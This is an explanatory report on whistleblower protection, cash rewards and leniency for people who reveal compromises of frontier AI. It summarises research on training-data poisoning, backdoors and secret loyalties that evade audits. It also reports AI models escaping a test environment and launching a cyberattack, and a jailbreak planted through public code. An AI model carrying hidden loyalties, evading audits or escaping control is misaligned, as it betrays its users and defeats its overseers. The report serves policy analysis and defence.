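# Rewards, leniency and legal protection for people who reveal compromises of AI systems

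## What counts as a compromise, who knows about it and why they stay silent

Disclosure incentives are rules, payments and promises that give people a reason to reveal a wrong or a danger that would otherwise stay hidden. They include laws that protect whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to a superior, an authority or the public), cash rewards for tips, reduced penalties for wrongdoers who confess, and bounties that software companies pay to outsiders who find flaws in their products. Governments and companies have relied on these incentives for decades in finance, aviation and computer security. Their use in artificial intelligence is recent and mainly concerns frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them.

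In frontier AI, a compromise is a theft, a hidden alteration or a concealed serious failure of an AI system or its safeguards. Such a secret is worth revealing, and a few people, or only one, may know about it.

### The kinds of compromise

Stealing a model means copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The thief can then run the model, study it or strip out its safeguards unobserved, and the owner may not notice the theft, because the original keeps working. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which produces only an imitation. The rival has to keep querying the original, so the owner can watch for suspicious traffic. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from three American agencies that six China-based firms had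 used distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Other compromises leave the model in place but change what it does. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. They consider sabotage easier to notice because routine performance tests would show the drop. Subversion often takes the form of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions chosen by whoever planted it. For instance, a coding model might write sound software for everyone except one government.

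A secret loyalty is broader. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an ambiguous public example. In July 2025 it turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts.

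Safeguards can also fail without any change to the model. Someone may discover a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden questions, and the compromise is then that person's knowledge of the technique.

Finally, a company may know that its own system has failed dangerously and keep quiet about it. The public can depend heavily on the company to disclose such failures, as an incident in July 2026 shows. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. The public learned where the attack came from because OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The models had broken out of a testing environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026).

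### Why testing finds so little

Engineers can't find a hidden behavior in a trained model by reading its instructions, as they could in an ordinary program, because the behavior is stored in billions of numbers along with everything else the model has learned. An attacker can plant such a behavior by controlling very little of the training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, a harmless stand-in for a real attack. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and to behave normally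 otherwise. The attack worked as well on the largest models as on the smallest, though the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. A general loyalty probably takes much more poisoned data than a fixed response to a trigger, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues, so a filter would have more to catch.

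Filters would still have to be extraordinarily good. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words). If a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would need to plant about 287 million tokens for enough to survive, or 0.00029% of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne assume that the result for 250 documents still holds for a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, and that a filter can recognise the poison. In one published attack they describe, an AI judge given an exact explanation of how the attack worked still failed to pick out the poisoned samples.

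Tests of the finished model have also done poorly, at least when the tester can only converse with it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when a user already held extreme views, and otherwise to behave as ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. They tried five questioning techniques on each model. Auditors who did not know the politician's name detected nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. When auditors knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most did far worse.

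Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could identify poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3% of the data, although its precision fell as that share fell. Even 3% is thousands of times the concentration of poisoned data in the 250-document experiment.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) obtained less discouraging results on a wider range of hidden behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one planted behaviour that it was trained not to admit. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation and 58% with the best added tool. Tools that inspect the model's internals did worse than the best conversational tools. This fits poorly with Banerjee and Aarne's view that inspecting a model's internals can often find backdoors that outside testing misses.

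Technical tools can detect some simple backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers, aided by the fact that backdoored models tend to leak fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor. It worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters, with few false alarms. But it needs the model's files, which frontier companies rarely share, and it works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response, whereas the responses of a model with a broad secret loyalty vary with the situation.

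These results show why testimony can be more useful than testing. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, knowing the beneficiary's name raised detection above zero, and a colleague who had overheard that name could report it. A witness can also say which training files to inspect. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that whistleblowing is particularly effective where insiders know things that outsiders cannot see.

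Banerjee and Aarne report one such case from outside the laboratory. They say that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and that this text entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get past its safety rules. The source they cite is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

Testimony still needs checking. When Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew both the politician and the activating condition, their questions exposed the mid-sized model's loyalty in 18% of attempts, compared with 4 to 8% when they named a different politician. That difference is hardly proof, so documents would help an accuser's case.

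### Who knows, and what silence is worth to them

The most likely witness is an innocent colleague, such as an engineer who notices a dataset that nobody can account for or a test result that was left out of the published safety report. This person gains nothing from the compromise, but staying silent protects their salary, company shares and relationships with colleagues.

Insiders have reason to fear retaliation and harm to their careers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% were employees of the organisation they reported. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers as a result of the episode. Beri and Baker expect whistleblowers in AI to have much to lose, because the careers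 are lucrative and the industry is tight-knit.

There may also be few such colleagues. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers divide work on data filters among separate teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline, though they concede that this concentrates power in the few who still do. Dividing the work would also keep honest employees from noticing what a dishonest one is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses staff reports as one way to check compliance with a treaty, but leaves open whether any incentive would overcome an employer's major effort to compartmentalise work and cultivate loyalty.

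An accomplice knows more than other witnesses and has more to lose by speaking. Even so, between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had some part in the wrongdoing. Silence keeps an accomplice out of court, but it is unclear how much legal risk that avoids. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, the likely statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that act covers an employee who uses authorized access to subvert a model.

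A company that discloses a compromise risks losing customers, being sued and attracting regulators' attention, and it may hope to repair the damage quietly. Banerjee, in an essay on the same threats, suspects that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage operations, since victims are reluctant to publicise them and attackers have no reason to. The company's leaders may sometimes be the culprits. Senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, so a report up the chain of command might reach the person it accuses.

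An outside researcher who has found a jailbreak or a backdoor may stay silent for fear of a lawsuit or the loss of an account, or may prefer to sell the finding. Payment from the developer can also keep a finding from the public. Rethink Priorities warns that companies may require bounty hunters to keep their submissions private, which would discourage them from publishing striking examples of AI risk.

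A government may learn of a compromise through espionage or its own tests. Staying silent protects its source and preserves the option of using the flaw against others.

The value of secrecy to the attacker depends on the kind of compromise. Stolen weights remain useful after the theft becomes known, but a backdoor loses its value once the developer withdraws the model. A secret loyalty may gain value over time. Banerjee's later essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that attackers will wait until models can train their successors and pass the loyalty on.

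### The disclosure condition

One inequality can express the choice that all of these parties face. Revealing a compromise pays better than silence when

qR + M − C − s > V − pS

The left side is what a person can expect from speaking, and the right side is what they can expect from staying silent. All amounts are in the same unit, such as dollars, and both chances are between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
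|---|---|
| R | the reward for disclosure |
| q | the chance of actually getting that reward |
| M | moral satisfaction from having spoken |
| C | the cost of speaking: retaliation, lost income, legal fees, lost friends |
| s | the penalty that remains after confession |
| V | the value of silence: continuing profit from the compromise, or continuing use of it |
| p | the chance that the compromise comes to light anyway |
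| S | the penalty in that event |

A salary that the person would lose by speaking up counts in C and not again in V. Every quantity is the person's own estimate, so a generous programme that nobody trusts has a low q regardless of its record.

Beri and Baker's cases give some idea of the terms. At least 87% of their whistleblowers had moral motives, and 27% had financial ones, although only four of the 30 used channels that could have rewarded them. In at least 40% of cases, the person doubted that anyone would act on the report. Such doubt lowers q, and probably M as well, since a warning that changes nothing brings little satisfaction. Because everyone in the sample chose to disclose, the figures cannot show how strong M is among people who kept quiet.

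The inequality also leaves out possible interactions between its terms. An offer of money might weaken the moral motive, so that M falls as R rises. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting, but they favour rewards.

Each policy changes a different term. Legal protection lowers C by forbidding retaliation or compensating people for it. Cash rewards raise R, and a payer with a reliable record raises q. Leniency, the reduction or cancellation of penalties for a wrongdoer who confesses and cooperates, lowers s. Better detection raises p, which makes silence riskier for anyone who faces a penalty.

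An innocent colleague has values of s, S and V close to zero, so the condition reduces to qR + M > C. Protection and rewards therefore strongly affect whether this person reports, while leniency and better detection have almost no effect.

An accomplice's position is harder. Suppose an accomplice would get no reward, feels no pull of conscience, would lose nothing by speaking, and gains nothing from silence except the chance of escaping punishment. The accomplice is then better off confessing only if the penalty after confession, s, is smaller than the full penalty times the chance of discovery, pS. If that chance is one in twenty, the authorities would have to waive more than 95% of the penalty. If p is close to zero, as the audits of narrow loyalties suggest it could be, only a reward or conscience can outweigh the losses from speaking (C) and the other benefits of silence (V), even with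 a full pardon.

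## Legal protection for staff of AI companies who report dangers

A 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork showed that the cost of speaking (C in the disclosure condition) can be high at an AI company, and that existing law did little to reduce it.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign contracts with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, the terms amounted to a lifelong ban on criticising the company, even when the criticism relied only on public information.

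Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the contract, putting nearly $2 million of equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, apologised and promised to leave the terms out of future contracts. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law gave him little protection. It still allows most such contracts, because American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. A judge might refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee has to decide whether to speak long before any judge rules.

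In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

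### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower statutes are suited to employees who report their employer's lawbreaking to the authorities. No federal statute protects whistleblowers across the whole private sector. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety and food processing, and the states have added their own. Where no statute applies, state courts may bar an employer from firing someone for a reason that violates clear public policy. But LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether a court will apply that doctrine to a given case.

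For AI, legal protection depends largely on the kind of compromise reported. Stealing model weights is a crime, so an employee who reports a theft is reporting illegal conduct. It is less clear whether giving a model a secret loyalty is illegal, because there are doubts about how computer-crime law applies to insiders. A company that plans to release a model despite alarming test results may be breaking no law.

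LawAI gives the example of a company that decides to release a model even though internal tests show that, with a little jailbreaking, it can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. Suppose the person who discovers this is a contract evaluator, and the company has heard the warning and met every legal requirement. Whether the evaluator can safely tell the government depends on where they work, who hired them and which statute they rely on.

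### State law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, whose general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, is fairly strong. It protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. It also prohibits company policies that stop employees from reporting. It doesn't protect an evaluator who isn't an employee and has no violation to report.

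California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, bars developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports, and must give whoever made the report monthly updates on any investigation.

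The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control. LawAI, writing about an early draft with a similar list, imagined a model that gives excellent guidance on conventional explosives and their use in terrorist attacks. The law would probably still not protect an employee who reported that danger.

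Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems and warned the government. SB 53 lists loss of control among the risks it covers, but the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to expect catastrophic harm.

The evaluator's bioweapon finding would probably meet the threshold, but the claim fails because the law's definition of a covered employee includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The early draft that LawAI described had a higher threshold, at more than 100 people, but also covered contractors. Under the enacted law, an engineer on another team who comes across a suspicious dataset may be no better protected than the contractor.

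New York's protection is broader. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects workers, including independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. If the evaluator worked in New York and had been hired directly by the developer, this statute would offer real protection. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of illegality, but Illinois is another exception. According to LawAI, an Illinois employee needs only a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

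### The European channel

The European Union has set up a reporting channel and broadened the definition of who may use it. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. For the first eight months users had to rely largely on that anonymity, because the EU's general protection against retaliation, set out in its Whistleblower Directive, did not cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026.

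The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed, volunteers and the staff of contractors and subcontractors. An evaluator could qualify for protection whether the developer hired them directly or through another organisation.

The report must concern a breach of the Act, which may still leave out dangers that are legal. In practice this is less of a problem in Europe, because the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Releasing a model known to greatly help bioweapon makers could be a breach, so a danger that is legal in California might be illegal in the EU. The evaluator would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the report was true.

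An evaluator in San Francisco could send a report through the European tool, since American companies that sell models in Europe must comply with the Act. However, the directive protects people who report through the national laws of EU member states, and an American contractor probably could not use those laws against an American company that ended a contract in California.

### The federal bills

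The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties, would be the first federal statute written for whistleblowers in AI. It would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have been interpreting it for decades.

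Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) review the bill clause by clause in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They support the bill but criticise much of its drafting. Two of them work for groups that campaign for such laws. Under the bill, an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and could report it to a superior, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. If the employer retaliated, the employee would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor. A successful claimant could recover their job, twice their lost pay with interest, damages and legal costs. Employers could not use a clause signed beforehand to force the dispute into private arbitration.

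The contributing-factor test matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, as a California law already does. The employer would have to produce evidence to rebut the presumption.

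The main objection to the bill's definition of danger is that it covers reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, whereas the older federal law requires only the danger. A whistleblower might therefore have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and the employer could cite almost any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. The phrase may be meant to give a company the chance to fix a problem before an employee reports it elsewhere. But the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so the first whistleblowers would bear the risk while courts decided what it meant.

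In the bioweapon case, an evaluator whom the developer had hired as an independent contractor would have a good claim under this bill, because the danger is specific and severe and the company responded by carrying on. The outcome would be much less certain if the developer had added a filter that the evaluator considered useless.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but Gitau and colleagues read the original bill as already covering independent contractors. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke,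 2026) compares the two versions, but on other subjects. In early December it was still unclear whether the final text would include the whistleblower amendment.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, offers less protection than Grassley's bill. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, with remedies much like those in Grassley's bill. Reporting a danger that breaks no law would not qualify. But the draft would require large developers to write a safety framework and comply with it, so an evaluator who saw the company break its own framework would have a violation to report. Companies would still have considerable influence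 over what their staff could safely disclose, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. The general whistleblower statutes in California and New York would remain in force because they apply to all industries, but SB 53's protections might not. If a court held that the draft displaced them, safety staff in California could lose their right to report catastrophic risks that don't involve breaking the law, and get no equivalent protection.

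In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the draft. The announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists audits, incident reports and risk assessments but does not mention whistleblowers. In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the provisions on incident reporting, independent verification and emergency orders do not ban retaliation. The sponsors appear to have dropped the draft's whistleblower section.

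The bill would create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. Officials would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public. A planned release may not count as an incident, so the evaluator might have to wait until something went wrong before reporting. The bill would limit state law on what developers disclose, how outsiders audit them and how they report incidents. These limits do not mention whistleblowing, so SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive.

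The FRONTIER Act was referred to committee on the day it was introduced, and the legislative tracker LegiScan lists no later action (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In late August one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

None of these federal proposals was law in early December 2026. The table shows how each measure applies to the evaluator who wants to report the bioweapon danger to an authority.

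| Measure | Status | Evaluator hired directly by the developer | Evaluator employed by an outside testing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | No protection | No protection |
| California SB 53 | In force | No protection, because contractors are not covered employees | No protection |
| New York Labor Law 740 | In force | Protection, if New York law applies | Doubtful |
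| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | In force | Protection in the EU, if there are grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | The same |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Protection, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably none against the developer |
| Defence-bill amendment | Proposed | Much the same as the bill above | Probably the same |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | No protection unless the company breaks federal AI law | Probably none |
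| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | A confidential channel for incidents, with no apparent ban on retaliation | The same |

### Testers who are not on the payroll

Developers rely on outside organisations to test models before release, some of them as unpaid partners. Gitau and colleagues argue that researchers at these organisations are well placed to see a developer publish only its favourable results, design a test that understates a model's abilities or mislead a regulator. But because these researchers work for the testing organisation, they would not be covered individuals if they reported the developer.

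Financial law once had a similar gap in whistleblower protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. Officials read the law narrowly and rejected many complaints because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

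Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone who has a written agreement with a company giving them access to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would also widen the definition of an employer to include any organisation that can influence the person's work through a written contract. A developer that punished an outside tester would then be liable even though it had never employed them.

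The remedies would also need to change. An unpaid tester loses no salary, so an award of double the lost salary would give them nothing. But a developer can take away their access to the model, which they may need for all their future work. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking a company's terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off, but they worry that a company could use the same terms against a tester whose findings were inconvenient. A court order to restore access would probably help such a tester more than damages would.

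The proposed definition would still leave out researchers who test a public model without any agreement. They risk a lawsuit or a closed account, and an employment law is poorly suited to protecting them.

### Equity and visas

Being paid partly in shares makes employees of AI companies unusually vulnerable to retaliation. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Employees of a private company usually cannot sell their shares on an open market and have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Because the company can decide who takes part, it can threaten an employee's savings as well as their future salary.

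The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers double back pay but does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think a court would probably restore vested shares and might compensate for unvested ones, which an employee earns only by staying at the company. They add that courts have often treated the value of unvested shares as speculative, and that one court recently held that stock options are not wages.

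An engineer on the median package who spent a year out of work would receive roughly $480,000 to $620,000 in double back pay if the court counted only cash, and about $1.1 million if it counted the whole package. Even the larger sum would not replace a $2 million stake like Kokotajlo's if the court refused to restore it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to specify in the statute that equity counts as back pay, and Sayidali and colleagues want it to name the clawback of shares as a form of retaliation.

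A $600,000 award would matter little to a large developer. Gitau and colleagues compare it with one company's annual stock compensation of $6 billion, of which it is 0.01%. They propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion, and criminal penalties for managers who knowingly retaliate. Fines that large would deter retaliation better, but they would not compensate the person who reported the danger.

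Many staff at frontier companies hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so dismissal can force them and their families to leave the country. The bill's list of forbidden retaliation does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation, and would let the person stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the case continued. Permission to stay during the case matters because winning years later does little for someone who has already left the country.

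For the same reason, they want courts to be able to preserve a whistleblower's job during the case. The bill as drafted compensates whistleblowers at the end of the case, if they win. In the disclosure condition, a late, uncertain remedy reduces C by much less than its face value.

### Agreements that deter even when they are void

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would prevent a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report. This would do much less for employees who are unsure whether the company will sue them than for those who know the law and are ready to defend themselves in court. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees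 don't know that they are.

A company therefore has little reason to remove a void clause, since keeping it does the company no harm and may stop someone from speaking. The clause can have this effect even if the company didn't intend it. LawAI points out that a cautious employer may simply write its agreements as broadly as it can.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has dealt with the problem by penalising companies for the agreement itself. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible violation of securities law. A company can break the rule just by presenting employees with a restrictive clause. The SEC does not have to show that the clause silenced anyone, and no employee has to sue. In fiscal year 2024 the agency brought a record number of cases under the rule, one of which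 ended in an $18 million penalty.

The rule moves the burden of knowing the law from the employee to the company, which must remove the clause or risk a fine. Sayidali and colleagues concede that companies still write such clauses because the clauses work. The record number of cases could reflect vigorous enforcement, common violations, or both.

Lawyers for current and former OpenAI employees have already invoked the rule, writing to the SEC in 2024 to argue that the company's agreements violated securities rules. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An employee could rely on it to report that a company misled investors about a model's safety, but it would not cover an evaluator who wants to warn the government about a dangerous release that breaks no law.

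Gitau and colleagues would extend the same idea to AI by forbidding employers to impose, maintain or threaten to enforce any agreement that a person could reasonably read as restricting a protected report. California's Section 1102.5 already bans policies that prevent reports of illegality, and its SB 53 bans contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks. A federal version could also cover contractors and less extreme dangers, if the underlying statute protected reports of those dangers.

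### The case for confidentiality

Employers have good reasons to want secrecy, and some of them concern public safety. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's weights or training methods by hiring one employee who knew them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publicly disclosing a dangerous ability might also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. An evaluator who published the prompts that produced the bioweapon advice could cause the harm they meant to prevent.

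This argument mostly concerns disclosure to the public or to competitors, and it is much weaker against a confidential report to an official equipped to protect the information. LawAI therefore recommends a designated office or hotline with experience in handling sensitive AI information, and suggests that industry would worry less if that were the only protected route. An employee would not usually need to copy the model's weights to report a danger, because a description of the test that revealed it and the result would often be enough for an investigator to demand the rest of the evidence.

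American trade secret law already makes a limited exception of this kind. Since 2016 people have been immune from liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like the older whistleblower statutes, the immunity may not apply if an evaluator's report contains trade secrets but the release is legal. Gitau and colleagues do not propose changing the immunity. A court might treat a company's lawsuit over a protected report as retaliation, but it would be safer for Congress to extend the immunity explicitly to confidential reports of serious danger.

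Employers have a stronger case against the proposal to protect public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect it when earlier reports had not led to adequate action, when the danger was imminent and serious, or when the person reasonably believed that official channels would be futile. They argue that people whose warnings have been ignored should not have to stay silent to avoid ruin, and that other countries already protect such people. The EU's directive, for example, protects public disclosure under broadly similar conditions.

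Their proposal excludes classified information, but that exclusion would miss much of the dangerous information, such as a universal jailbreak or a company's bioweapon test results, which may never have been classified. A better rule might protect a person who tells the public that a danger exists and what kind it is, but not anyone who publishes instructions or weights. The evaluator could then say that the company was about to release a model that had failed a bioweapons test, without showing anyone how to repeat the result.

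### Use of the channels

No published figures show how many people have used the AI Office's tool or the internal channels that SB 53 requires. California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, but only for employee reports that the attorney general's office has reviewed. The law does not require companies to publish how many internal reports they receive.

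A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that there were few dangers, that companies were resolving problems internally, or that employees were afraid or had never heard of the channels. LawAI expects an AI-specific law to encourage reports partly through publicity, since people who already had some protection might learn of it for the first time.

Potential whistleblowers may also be unsure whether what they have seen is dangerous. Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, lets them put questions to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Karl Koch founded the initiative, which helped produce the analysis by Gitau and colleagues. It also helps insiders find lawyers and offers grants for their legal defence, which makes reporting less expensive for people whom the statutes do not yet cover.

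## Cash rewards for whistleblowers in securities and antitrust law

An employee who wins a retaliation case is usually no better off than a colleague who kept quiet. A cash reward can make disclosure pay better than silence. Most proposals for rewarding AI whistleblowers follow a programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, under which the SEC pays people whose tips lead to large penalties for breaking securities law.

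### How the SEC programme works

A whistleblower must give the SEC original information, which means facts drawn from their own knowledge or analysis. An employee who saw a fraud happen can qualify, and so can an outsider who worked it out from published accounts. The tip must also be voluntary, meaning it must arrive before the SEC or certain other authorities ask the person about the subject.

If a whistleblower's tip leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can apply for 10 to 30% of the money the SEC collects. Winning an award doesn't guarantee a payment. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an informant who explained complicated transactions to investigators and pointed them to key witnesses and documents. The SEC granted the informant an award in September 2025 but paid nothing, because it had not yet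 collected any money from the wrongdoers.

The SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund that it fills with penalties, so Congress does not have to vote on each year's awards. The fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025.

When the largest possible award would be $5 million or less, SEC rules presume that the whistleblower should get the full 30%. The SEC may award less if the person gave little help, delayed unreasonably or took part in the misconduct. In bigger cases, the SEC sets the percentage by weighing how significant the information was, how much the person helped afterwards and whether investors were still losing money. Reporting to the employer first is optional but can raise the award. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC cut eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long.

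Accomplices can also receive awards, though usually smaller ones. The SEC reduced four awards that year because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. Someone convicted of a related crime gets nothing, and someone who planned the scheme cannot count the resulting sanctions towards an award. The programme does not protect anyone from prosecution. In the disclosure condition, it raises an accomplice's R without changing s, the penalty that remains after confession.

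Whistleblowers can submit a tip to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer. They have to identify themselves to the agency before it pays them, but it keeps their names confidential and leaves them out of its published award orders. An employee can therefore report a fraud, collect several million dollars and keep working in the same industry, provided the employer doesn't work out who reported it.

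### The chance of payment

The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid 47 people. It is misleading to calculate a tipster's odds of being paid from these figures, which give about one in 530, low enough to put off almost anyone with a career to lose.

Two people sent about 14,000 of the tips and everyone else sent about 11,000, according to *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, an analysis by the law firm Carlton Fields. The same pair sent roughly 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025. Most of the people paid in 2024 had probably sent their tips years earlier, because an award comes only after an investigation, a penalty and a separate claim. Many tips also concern conduct that breaks no securities law or would never bring a penalty above $1 million.

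Decisions on award claims are a somewhat better guide. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, a success rate of about 15%. The denials include claimants whose tips investigators never used and people who claimed a share of cases they had nothing to do with. An insider with documents proving a large fraud should have much better odds, but the SEC does not publish a success rate for such insiders.

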